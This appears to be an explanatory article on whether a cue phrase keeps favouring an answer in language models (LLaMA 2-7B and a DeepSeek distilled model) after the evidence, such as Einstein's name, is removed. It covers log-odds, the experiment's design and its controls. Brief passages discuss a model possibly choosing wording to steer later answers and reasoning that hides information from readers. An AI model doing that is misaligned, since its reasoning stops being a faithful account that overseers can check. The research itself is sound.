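# Whether language models still favour an answer after its evidence is removed from the prompt

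## What do "evidence", "cue" and "favouring an answer" mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and the text a user gives it is its prompt. Some words in a prompt give good reason to expect a particular continuation. Others give little or no reason to expect it but may still make the model more likely to produce it. One way to separate the two influences is to delete the words that give good reason, keep the others, and measure whether those still make that continuation more likely.

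*Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces an experiment on two small models with the example of a prompt about a student who listened to Einstein's lecture. A model continues the prompt with "he learned the theory of", and the next word is "relativity". Einstein's name alone makes that word a sensible guess, since he is the physicist behind the theory of relativity. The question is whether "he learned the theory of" still raises the chance of "relativity" when the phrase is kept unchanged but Einstein is replaced with Lily, a name with no theory attached.

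### How a model gets to its next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the probabilities add up to 1. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the toy vocabulary has four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

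The entries in the vocabulary are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while the German word "Energieinhalt" is three tokens in the textbook's example.

The model first computes a raw score for each token, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In the toy example, the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, the powers of e are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and their total is 7.5. Dividing 3.32 by 7.5 gives the probability of 0.44 for "all". Because the probabilities always add up to 1, a token's probability can rise either because its own score went up or because other tokens' scores went down.

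To write more than one word, the program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the end of the text so far (the context), and runs the network on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77 once "all" is added to the context.

The Lily test depends on this. To score "relativity" as the next word, the network uses the whole string, including both Einstein and "the theory of". The model wrote the second part itself, but that doesn't affect the probabilities, which depend only on the tokens and their order. An experimenter can therefore add "he learned the theory of" to the end of the Lily prompt, where the model never wrote it, and measure the next-word probabilities as if it had.

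A phrase may favour an answer by itself because of how models are pretrained. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over billions of words of text and have it predict each next token. The penalty at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the developers' software adjusts the network to reduce that penalty. Using anything in the context that improves the prediction lowers the penalty, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". From enough sentences like it, a model may come to associate professors with male pronouns. Models learn who wrote *A Room of One's Own* through the same process.

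### Evidence and cue

The evidence in a prompt is the part that gives a reader good reason to expect the answer. In the running example, the evidence is one name. This definition is close to the ordinary philosophical use, in which "evidence" and "reason to believe" are more or less synonyms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The name counts as evidence whether or not the model uses it, and finding out whether the model does requires testing.

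A cue is wording that may make the model favour an answer but does not establish it by itself. For example, a reader can tell from "he learned the theory of" that the name of a theory, or of a subject with a theory, is probably coming. The phrase does not establish which one, since several would fit, such as evolution, music or games. A phrase still counts as a cue if it turns out to have no effect on the model.

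The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. "The theory of" rules out most of the dictionary, and a betting person would put more money on "relativity" after it than after "the colour of". So a cue can carry a little support for the answer, and a fair test needs a comparison phrase that carries the same little support in different words. That is the job of the reworded cue, a paraphrase meant to keep the meaning and change the wording. For "he learned the theory of", Huang and colleagues use "he studied the principle of". If only the meaning of the phrase counted, "relativity" should be about equally probable after either. (Whether "principle" means quite what "theory" means is open to argument.)

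| Term | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | x | "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and" |
| Evidence | none | "Einstein's" |
| Evidence-removed prompt | x′ | "A student listened to Lily's lecture, and" |
| Cue | u | "he learned the theory of" |
| Reworded cue | u′ | "he studied the principle of" |
| Answer token | r | "relativity", or its first piece |

Pairing each of the two prompts with each of the two cues gives four texts, and the model assigns the answer token a probability after each one. For example, p(r | u, x′) is the probability of "relativity" given the Lily prompt followed by "he learned the theory of".

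The answer token is the word whose probability the experimenter measures, or the first piece of that word if the model splits it. In the experiment's test cases, the token for "relativity" is "relativ". Measuring only the first piece is slightly imprecise, since "relativ" could also begin "relativism", but it gives one number at one position in the text.

### Log-odds

Probabilities are awkward to compare with each other. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 are both four percentage points, yet the first makes a word five times as likely and the second hardly changes anything. Researchers often use log-odds instead. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

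log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The conversion is easy to do by hand:

- If p = 0.5, the odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1, and ln 1 = 0. Even odds sit at zero.
- If p = 0.9, the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and ln 9 is about 2.2.
- If p = 0.01, the odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the logarithm is about −4.6.

The sigmoid function, which Jurafsky and Martin define as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds z back to a probability. Log-odds of −3, for example, give a probability of 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.047.

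Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. One unit multiplies them by 2.7 and two units by 7.4, wherever the answer started. The effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting point. A gain of two units takes an answer from 0.7% to 4.7% if it starts at −5, from 50% to 88% if it starts at 0, and from 95.3% to 99.3% if it starts at 3. The change in log-odds therefore measures how strongly the words affected the answer, but you also need the starting point to know whether the answer ended up likely.

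Engineers use the word "logit" for both log-odds and the raw scores that go into softmax. The two are equal in a yes-or-no classifier but not in a language model, where a token's log-odds equal its raw score minus the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all the other tokens. In the toy example, "all" has a raw score of 1.2 and the sum for the other three tokens is 4.18, so its log-odds are 1.2 − ln 4.18 = 1.2 − 1.43 = −0.23. A phrase can therefore raise the log-odds of "relativity" without changing its raw score, by lowering the raw scores of other words.

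### Three things "favouring" can mean

In this invented example, the model gives "relativity" a probability of 0.007 after the Lily prompt with the reworded cue and 0.047 with the original one. Does the model favour "relativity"?

The model favours "relativity" if favouring an answer means giving it more probability than before, or more than in some comparison text, because its probability has risen almost sevenfold. But "relativity" may well not be the most probable word. If "music" has a probability of 0.2, it is still far more probable, and the cue has only moved "relativity" up a few places in the ranking.

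What a model writes also depends partly on how its operator sets it to choose tokens. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so "relativity" would never appear. Under random sampling it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "relativity" would appear about once in 21 tries. Most systems use something in between. A common method is temperature sampling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before softmax. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the prompt, "So long and thanks for", and the raw scores stay the same while the temperature changes. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four candidate words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

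Huang and colleagues measure the change in probability. They take the probabilities directly from the network's output, with no sampling at that step, and compare log-odds. This is the most sensitive of the available measures because it can detect an effect far too weak to change a single word of output, but it is also the furthest from anything a user would notice. Studies that count written answers are less sensitive but closer to what users see, and a finding from one kind of study does not automatically hold for the other. For example, *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that when models tuned to follow instructions answer multiple-choice questions, the option with the highest first-token probability may differ from the option the model then writes.

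### Longer answers, and why the difference matters

Much of the research on this subject concerns model-written text far longer than the five words of "He learned the theory of", and it uses a few more terms. A base model has had only pretraining, so it continues text and has no special training in following instructions. A reasoning model has had further training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its final answer.

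A chain of thought becomes part of the context, just as "he learned the theory of" does. It may put pages of the model's own text between the question and the final answer, and any sentence in those pages could act as a cue.

An attention head is a component of the network that weighs the earlier tokens and adds information from them to its representation of the current one. It compares a vector (a list of numbers) for the current token with a vector for each earlier token, and the better the match, the more that earlier token contributes. Every layer has many heads side by side, and Jurafsky and Martin explain that different heads may respond to different kinds of pattern. At the last word of "he learned the theory of", one head could be drawing on "Einstein's" and another on "theory".

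Both routes from the Einstein prompt end at "relativity", so the output does not show whether the model's answer came from the name, the phrase, or both. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model used the evidence it was given. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) makes the same point about chains of thought, where the final answer can be right even though some steps depart from the documents in the prompt.

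They also separate two properties that are often both called "faithful". Reasoning has context faithfulness if every step follows from the supplied text, and process faithfulness if the written steps reflect how the model really reached its decision. A step can have either one without the other. The Lily test is closer to the second, because it examines what influenced the model. If the model had written "Einstein taught relativity, so the student learned relativity", a reader could check that sentence against the prompt and common knowledge, find little to object to, and still not know whether the name had influenced the answer.

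People often give a model a document because the answer depends on details in that document, such as an unusual clause in a contract or the unusual course of a patient's illness. A model that relies on familiar wording may do very well on ordinary contracts and patients, but it can give the same answer even when the one fact that should have changed it is different.

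## What happened when researchers removed the evidence and kept the cue?

Huang and colleagues presented their experiment in a short paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. In the first of the experiment's two main parts, the researchers keep the evidence in the prompt and swap the cue for its reworded version to see how much less likely the answer becomes. In the second, they remove the evidence and make the same swap.

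The second part tests whether the cue works only by directing the model back to the evidence. For instance, "the theory of" might make the network give more weight to a physicist's name earlier in the text. In that case, the wording could matter a good deal while Einstein is in the prompt, but it should matter very little once Lily replaces Einstein. If it matters about as much with Lily, the phrase favours the answer by itself.

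### The two models

The first model, LLaMA 2-7B, is a base model from a family that Meta introduced in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). "7B" means it has roughly seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is about the same size but had very different training. The Chinese company DeepSeek first built a much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes part of the training, in which the larger model wrote out solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program rewarded the ones that ended in the right answer. DeepSeek then used distillation, training small models to imitate text from the larger one. The small models built on Qwen, another family of Chinese models, learned from about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning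 LLMs* (2026).

Both models are small and were well behind the best systems by the time the paper came out. The prompts are short story openings, not questions, so the experiment does not use the second model's training in solving problems.

### How the researchers built the test cases

Huang and colleagues first picked well-known people or other entities from physics, psychology, political science, history and literature, then listed answers with strong ties to each one. Einstein's list includes "relativity" and "spacetime", and Freud's includes "subconscious" and "psychoanalysis". The test set also contains famous places, such as the Taj Mahal and Mount Fuji.

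OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote the prompts. Each one had to contain the name and no other word related to the answers. In one prompt, a student wanders through Freud's old study on an autumn afternoon. Only Freud's name points to psychoanalysis, so the researchers can remove all the evidence by changing the name.

Next, the researchers had LLaMA 2-7B continue each prompt until one of the preset answers appeared. They used the text it wrote before the answer as the cue. If no preset answer had appeared after 40 tokens, they discarded the sample. The cues printed in the paper range from 4 to 29 words.

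GPT-5.2 also wrote the reworded cues. It received only the cue and instructions to keep the meaning exactly the same, change the wording as much as possible, and avoid adding information or hinting at an answer to any question in the text. Without the prompt or the answer, it had no information about which word the researchers were going to measure. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) state that they used no human annotators in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form that accompanies the paper. The claim that each pair of cues has the same meaning therefore depends on how well GPT-5.2 followed its instructions.

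For the second part of the experiment, the researchers replaced each name with something neutral. People became James, Carl or Tom, and landmarks became "the mountain" or "the building". These are six of the printed cases:

| Evidence | Replacement | End of the cue | End of the reworded cue | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | James | "the theory of" | "the principle of" | "relativ" |
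| Isaac Newton | Carl | "discovered the law of" | "revealed the rule of" | "universal" |
| Barack Obama | Mikl | "I'm thinking about the" | "I'm pondering the" | "economy" |
| Big Ben | the building | "past the Houses of" | "past the UK" | "Parliament" |
| Taj Mahal | the mountain | "who had come to" | "had arrived to" | "India" |
| Mount Fuji | the mountain | "the iconic symbol of" | "the defining emblem of" | "Japan" |

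Some of these pairs are much closer in meaning than others. The Mount Fuji pair is nearly identical in meaning, while "the Houses of" and "the UK" refer to different things.

The paper prints fifteen cases, which it describes as a subset, but does not give the total. The smallest total that fits every percentage it reports is 17 (for example, 14 out of 17 is 82.4%).

The description of the data mentions only LLaMA as the writer of the cues, so it is also unclear where the cues for the second model, DeepSeek's, came from. That model may have written its own cues by the same procedure, or the researchers may have measured its response to LLaMA's.

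### With the evidence in place

The researchers write the log-odds of the answer token as C(r | u, x), with C for the model's confidence.

For each sample they calculated C once with the original cue and once with the reworded one, leaving the prompt alone. The cue effect is the difference:

C(r | u, x) − C(r | u′, x)

The Einstein case compares the score of "relativ" after "the theory of" with its score after "the principle of". Both texts mention Einstein.

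LLaMA's confidence fell in every sample when the reworded cue was inserted. It fell by more than one unit in 82.4% of samples, and the average drop in those samples was 2.23 units, which cuts the odds of the answer to about a ninth.

The results for DeepSeek's model were more mixed. Its confidence fell by more than one unit in 52.9% of samples, fell by a unit or less in about a third, and rose slightly in 11.8%. But its large drops averaged 3.17 units, more than LLaMA's.

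A reader who could see Einstein's name would expect "relativity" after either phrase, but the models' probabilities depended heavily on the phrase in most samples. That alone doesn't show that the original phrase leads the models to "relativity" without the name, since it might just be better at getting them to use the name.

### With the evidence removed

The second comparison is the same except that the evidence-removed prompt x′ replaces x:

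C(r | u, x′) − C(r | u′, x′)

The researchers attach LLaMA's earlier continuation to a prompt about someone else. In the first printed example, a visitor passes a classroom where James is speaking, and the text still leads up to "the theory of", with no mention of what James teaches. If the original wording still makes "relativ" more likely than the paraphrase does, the difference is positive, which indicates transfer.

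The effect transferred. LLaMA's log-odds for the answer were on average 2.24 units higher with the original cue (standard deviation 1.36), and a gain of that size multiplies the odds by about nine. The gain was more than one unit in 76.5% of samples.

For DeepSeek's model, the original cue raised the answer's log-odds in 58.8% of samples, by an average of 3.37 units (standard deviation 2.21). It lowered them in the other samples, but never by more than one unit. The 3.37 average covers only the samples that gained. Across all samples, the average must lie between roughly 1.6 and 2.0, so the two models are closer than they appear from the headline numbers.

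These gains are about as large as the losses in the first part. LLaMA's gain was 2.24, compared with an earlier loss of 2.23, although the earlier figure leaves out samples that moved by less than a unit. If the cues had worked mainly by directing the model back to the name, removing the name should have made the effect much smaller.

Both halves of each comparison use the same prompt, so the difference measures the effect of the cue's wording, not the effect of Einstein's name. The name may well have made "relativity" far more likely with either cue. The differences also don't show how probable the answer was after the James prompt, only that it was usually more probable with one wording than with the other.

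### Dividing the score among the words

Huang and colleagues also tried to trace the answer's score back to individual words. They used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It divides a network's output among its inputs, giving each input a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed.

A simpler approach would be to measure the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. But the gradient can miss an input's contribution if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a function that equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

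Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a neutral baseline, which for text can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient between them

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real network, a computer approximates the average from the gradients at many points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points were enough in practice, and Huang, Zhang and Zhang used 1,000.

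The attributions had a larger sum with the original cue than with the reworded one. This adds little to the first two comparisons, which had already shown that the original cue usually gives the answer a higher score. The attributions of all the inputs always add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. With a common baseline, a higher score must therefore have a larger sum.

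How credit is divided among individual words may be more informative than the total. If "theory" received nearly all the credit in the Einstein cases, that would point to a single association, though the result would depend somewhat on the method. For a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley-Shubik, an older method from economics, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

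### How the researchers explain the effect

Huang and colleagues call the effect "non-literal biasing". A word's connotations are the associations it carries besides its literal meaning. In their account, "the theory of" has a connotation of relativity that "the principle of" lacks, even though the two phrases are supposed to mean the same thing. The connotation belongs to the words, so it is still present in a prompt about James or Lily.

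The researchers connect this to a wider puzzle about long-range dependency, where the right next word depends on something much earlier in the text. The usual explanation is that the network draws directly on the distant passage. The transfer result suggests that the passage's influence may instead be relayed through the words in between. Einstein's name first makes the model more likely to write "the theory of", and that phrase then makes "relativity" more likely. By the time the model reaches the answer, the words just before it already favour the right choice, so the network can rely less on the distant name. In a long answer, the relay could have many stages, each passing on some of the influence of the text before it.

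The researchers raise the possibility that a model may use such words "intentionally", choosing wording that seems unrelated to the answer because it will help produce the answer later. Both comparisons start with the cue already present, so they measure how the words affect the next token but don't show why the model wrote them.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had tested a similar idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked whether a model might store useful information in its choice of words, where a human reader would not notice it. A model with 175 billion parameters wrote chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and a second model paraphrased the opening steps without seeing the question. The first model then continued from the paraphrase and answered. Accuracy hardly changed on nearly all of the tasks, and they concluded that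 the particular phrasing was unlikely to be what made the reasoning useful.

The two findings are compatible, because an answer can lose two units of log-odds, for example by falling from 99% to 93%, and remain the model's answer. The 2023 test also let the model write more reasoning after the paraphrase, so it could return to its own wording, whereas in the 2026 experiment the answer token comes immediately after the reworded cue.

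Quanshi Zhang's earlier research also looked at models relying on words they shouldn't. Zhang was the corresponding author of *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which tested models on legal cases and scored their answers with the same log-odds formula. In one case, Andy chases someone with an axe and Bob hits someone with a shovel, and the model has to name Andy's offence, which is assault. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases in such cases into three groups. Some are relevant to the judgment, such as "with an axe", and some are irrelevant, such as "morning". Others, such as "with a shovel", should have no influence because they concern somebody else.

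The researchers then hid the phrases in every possible combination, 1,024 of them for a case with ten phrases, and recorded the score each time. This showed how much of the score came from particular phrases acting together. If "chased" adds one unit alone, "with an axe" adds one unit alone, and the two together add five, the extra three units come from the combination. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* found that more than half of the combinations it examined were clearly unreasonable grounds for the judgment, even where the judgment was right. One of the four models was a larger version of the DeepSeek model in the 2026 experiment.

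In the legal cases, the stray phrases came from the user's text, whereas the newer paper studies words that a model writes for itself. That is why the question arises of whether the model chooses them to help itself. The description fits LLaMA, which wrote the cues. If the researchers also tested DeepSeek's model on LLaMA's cues, those results show that the words affect a second model, but they cannot show that the second model chooses words to help itself.

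## How is the remaining effect of a cue measured?

The four texts that Huang and colleagues compare form a two-by-two design, shown below with invented numbers. The rows vary whether the prompt contains the evidence, and the columns vary the cue. Each cell gives the log-odds of "relativity", with the probability in brackets.

| | Original cue, "the theory of" | Reworded cue, "the principle of" | Cue effect |
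|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence present (Einstein) | 1.5 (82%) | −1.0 (27%) | 2.5 |
| Evidence removed (Lily) | −3.0 (4.7%) | −5.0 (0.7%) | 2.0 |

The last column gives the cue effect, which is the first score in each row minus the second. The interaction is the cue effect with the evidence minus the effect without it, or 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. The retention ratio is the effect without the evidence divided by the effect with it, or 2.0/2.5 = 80%. If the cue effect is the same for Lily as for Einstein, the interaction is zero and the ratio is 100%. If the cue works only by directing the model back to Einstein's name, the Lily row shows no cue effect and the ratio is zero.

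You can also read the grid by columns. Replacing Lily with Einstein raises the score by 4.5 units with the original cue and by 4.0 with the reworded one. The difference is again 0.5, so the interaction also measures how much more the name raises the score when the original phrase follows it. In this example, the name affects the score about twice as much as the phrase does, even though most of the phrase's effect transfers. A high retention ratio therefore doesn't mean that the evidence has no effect on the score.

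The ratio is unreliable when the effect with the evidence is small. An item with cue effects of 0.1 with the evidence and 0.6 without it has a retention ratio of 600%, although the interaction is only −0.5. Averaging the effects over many items before dividing is safer. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) compares prompts in which someone shops at a cosmetics store with prompts in which someone walks past one. The walking-past prompts retained 81% of the average shift in log-odds between "she" and "he", and 73% of the shift in written answers.

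### Why both rows are needed

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a similar design for experiments that copy internal values from one run of a network into another. One test breaks part of a working example to see whether that part is necessary, and the other adds one part to a broken example to see whether it is sufficient. They warn that the two tests can give very different results.

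The same warning applies to the grid. Suppose "relativity" becomes likely only when the prompt contains both Einstein's name and "the theory of". Changing the phrase then has a large effect in the Einstein row and none in the Lily row. If either one is enough, changing the phrase has little effect in the Einstein row but a large effect in the Lily row. An experimenter who ran only the Einstein row would conclude in the second case that the phrase hardly mattered.

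For LLaMA, the published averages give a retention ratio of about 100% (2.24 / 2.23). But the 2.23 seems to leave out the 17.6% of samples whose score fell by one unit or less. Including them lowers the average with the evidence present to between about 1.84 and 2.01, which raises the ratio to between 111% and 122%. That would mean the wording mattered slightly more after the evidence was removed, but with perhaps 17 samples and a standard deviation of 1.36, a difference that small could easily be chance.

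The same arithmetic for DeepSeek's model gives an average cue effect of roughly 1.6 to 2.0 units in each row. The effect may have grown or shrunk a little, but it can't have shrunk by much more than a quarter.

### What a gain of 2.24 does to the answer

LLaMA's average gain of 2.24 multiplies the odds by about 9.4. Huang and colleagues found that all of LLaMA's scores lay between −9 and −3 with the evidence removed and the reworded cue in place.

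| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | Probability after a gain of 2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.012% | 0.12% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 6% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 32% |

An answer that starts at −9 remains very unlikely, with a probability of about 1 in 860. An answer that starts at −3 rises to 32%, but it would still rank second if another word had 40%.

A large effect can appear in every sample without changing any answer. If the answer's log-odds start at −5 in ten prompts and rise by 2.24 in each, its odds increase ninefold, but a rival word with a probability of 20% would still be more likely than the answer in all ten.

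Huang and colleagues don't report where the answer ranked among the possible next words, or what either model wrote, after the evidence was removed from the prompt. Some answers may well have ranked first. Starting scores for DeepSeek's model were below −3.3, and in the samples where the score rose, the average gain was 3.37. That gain would raise an answer that started just below −3.3 to a probability of about 50%, but an answer that started much lower would have stayed improbable.

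Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, checked both probabilities and written answers. They put a true but irrelevant sentence before a factual question. The sentence shifted the probabilities of possible answers and cut the average accuracy of six models from 74.1% to 55.9%.

For another comparison, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracked how far models' beliefs in a hypothesis moved as the models read sixteen short pieces of evidence. The model that moved furthest toward the truth gained an average of about one unit of log-odds (reported as 4.37 decibans, an older unit for the same quantity). LLaMA's gain from a change of phrase was more than twice that. However, the two figures measure rather different things, because movements away from the truth lower the 4.37 average.

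### Why an ideal predictor would also show transfer

Under a simple assumption, probability theory implies that the cue effect should be exactly the same in both rows, so a sensible model would still respond to the phrase once Einstein is gone.

By Bayes' rule, a new piece of information multiplies the odds of an answer by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the information when the answer follows, divided by the probability of seeing it when something else follows. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives this as a reason for measuring a model's beliefs in log-odds, where each piece of information adds a fixed amount.

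Now assume that the evidence E and the cue u are independent once you know whether the answer follows. Among passages that continue with "relativity", the ones that mention Einstein are no more and no less likely to contain "the theory of" than the ones that don't, and the same holds among passages that continue with something else. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, and the log-odds are a sum:

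log-odds(r | E, u) = log-odds(r) + ln[ P(E | r) / P(E | not r) ] + ln[ P(u | r) / P(u | not r) ]

Writing the same line for the reworded cue u′ and subtracting it removes the first two terms. The difference contains only the likelihood ratios of the two cues:

cue effect = ln[ P(u | r) / P(u | not r) ] − ln[ P(u′ | r) / P(u′ | not r) ]

The cue effect no longer depends on the evidence, so replacing Einstein with Lily can't change it. The interaction is therefore zero and the retention ratio is 100%.

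Suppose the odds of "relativity" start at 1 to 1,000. Einstein's name multiplies them by 100, and Lily's leaves them unchanged. The original phrase, "the theory of", multiplies them by 50, and the reworded one, "the principle of", by 5. With Einstein, the odds are 5 after the original phrase and 0.5 after the reworded one, which are probabilities of 83% and 33%. With Lily, the odds are 0.05 and 0.005, or 4.8% and 0.5%. The original phrase gives odds ten times higher with either name, so the cue effect is ln 10, or 2.3. This result looks much like LLaMA's, although the calculation contains no error.

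Real evidence and cues are rarely independent in this way, and one can weaken or strengthen the effect of the other. Einstein's name and "the theory of" both suggest a passage about science, so the phrase adds less when the name is present and should have a larger effect in the Lily row. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that multiplying the ratios over-counts evidence when observations overlap. But the name and the phrase can also complement each other, since the phrase indicates that the name of a theory is coming and Einstein's name indicates which theory. The phrase should then have a larger effect in the Einstein row. An ideal predictor could therefore have a retention ratio above or below 100%.

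Training gives language models some tendency to behave like ideal predictors of text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that minimizing the usual training penalty, the average of −ln p, brings a model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in its training text. This encourages calibration, meaning that things a model gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, even though they are trained only to predict the next token.

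The argument requires slightly more than calibration. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but ignores each day's conditions. A predictor that uses everything in the text would also match the frequencies after each particular phrase. If, in passages about people like Lily, writers put "relativity" after "the theory of" more often than after "the principle of", that predictor will give "relativity" a higher probability after "the theory of", the original cue.

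Transfer alone is therefore not an error. Huang and colleagues describe the model as mistakenly attaching the connotation of relativity to the phrase, but a model that had learned English perfectly could also pass their test for transfer. To show that the model made a mistake, they would have to show that the effect is larger than the frequencies in ordinary text justify.

The defence also has limits, because the evidence-removed prompts are unusual text. Each joins a new name to a continuation that LLaMA wrote about somebody else. Training tends to produce good probabilities for text like the training data, but guarantees little for other text.

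Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also measured how nine models depart from Bayes' rule. They gave the models arithmetic problems along with a message containing an answer from a user or a calculator. Under Bayes' rule, a model would keep its full log-odds between two answers from before the message and add the message's contribution. The models kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of those earlier log-odds. When two independent messages arrived, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect.

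### What to compare the cue with

Every cue effect is a difference from some comparison text, or control, and changing the control changes what the effect means.

**Rewording the cue** cancels whatever the two phrases have in common, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the wording, provided the meanings match. It doesn't show which score is unusual. In the Taj Mahal case, "had come to" becomes "had arrived to", which is poor English before "India", so the gap may exist partly because the clumsy phrase makes "India" less likely. The selection also favoured the original cues, which the researchers kept because LLaMA had gone on to write the answer after them. The paraphrases didn't have to meet that condition.

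**Omitting the cue** measures everything the phrase contributes, including grammar, so it is a poor control for the Lily test. "A student listened to Lily's lecture, and relativity" is barely grammatical, so almost any sensible phrase before the answer would seem to have a very large effect. Omission works better when the cue is a separate sentence. Liu and Chu can delete "Paris is part of France" and leave the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" intact.

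Omitting the phrase can also give a different result from rewording it when a model departs from Bayes' rule. Suppose a phrase halves the existing log-odds and then adds 3 units, much as the messages in Kawada and Kellis's experiment did. If the log-odds before the phrase are 2 with Einstein and −4 with Lily, they become 4 and 1. Compared with no phrase, the effect is 2 units for Einstein and 5 for Lily, a retention ratio of 250%. If the reworded phrase also halves the log-odds but adds only 1 unit, they become 2 and −1. The halving then cancels in the comparison between the two phrases, so the cue effect is 2 units for both names and the ratio is 100%.

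The cue can be compared with **a generic phrase**, which keeps the kind of sentence but removes the particular idea. Chen and colleagues compare "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with "Someone was walking down the street". Any difference in the pronouns should come from the store, but the sentences also differ in other ways. As a check, they tested concepts with no gender stereotype and found that even these shifted the pronouns slightly toward "she". This shift increases the measured effect of stereotypically female concepts and reduces that of stereotypically male ones, so it cancels when they average over both groups. It can still distort the result for either group alone.

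**A content-free prompt** keeps the cue and blanks out the subject, which adds a third row to the grid. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) replaced the name in a sentence about someone's religious affiliation with a meaningless placeholder. BERT, an older model that fills in gaps in text, still gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. They measured bias as the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every religion is equally likely.

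An ideal predictor would not meet that standard. Some answers are more common than others, and a predictor with no information about the subject should favour the common ones. In one test set that Xu and colleagues used, "jazz" is the right answer to more than 70% of the questions about musical genre, so giving every genre the same chance would be a poor guess.

The replacement for the evidence needs the same care as the replacement for the cue, because an experiment tests only what the replacement changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The country changes, but both prompts are about a political leader, so comparing them can't detect anything that depends on that shared feature.

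### What to measure

The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. These are the cue effects from the invented grid at the start of the section, calculated in three ways from the same four probabilities:

| Scale | Cue effect with Einstein | Cue effect with Lily | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.5 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Log-probability, ln p | 1.11 | 1.96 | 176% |
| Probability | 55 points | 4 points | 7% |

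The cue keeps most of its effect on the first scale, has a stronger effect than before on the second and has almost none left on the third. The last row is more useful for estimating how often the answer will appear, while log-odds are more useful for judging whether the cue influences the model as strongly as before.

The log-probability result arises because a probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't rise above zero. *Forbidden Facts* points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability. The same change adds 9.2 to the log-odds. The two scales nearly agree for rare answers, so the choice matters mostly in the row with the evidence. Liu and Chu average the log-probability over all the tokens in a sentence, which can also hide where a change happened. In a six-token sentence, a gain of 12 on one token gives the same average as a gain of 2 on every token.

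The choice between probabilities and raw scores can also change where an effect seems to come from. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) analysed the same intervention on two scales. The effect was much more concentrated on the last word of the prompt's subject when measured by probability (a ratio of 4.33) than by the difference between two raw scores (1.22).

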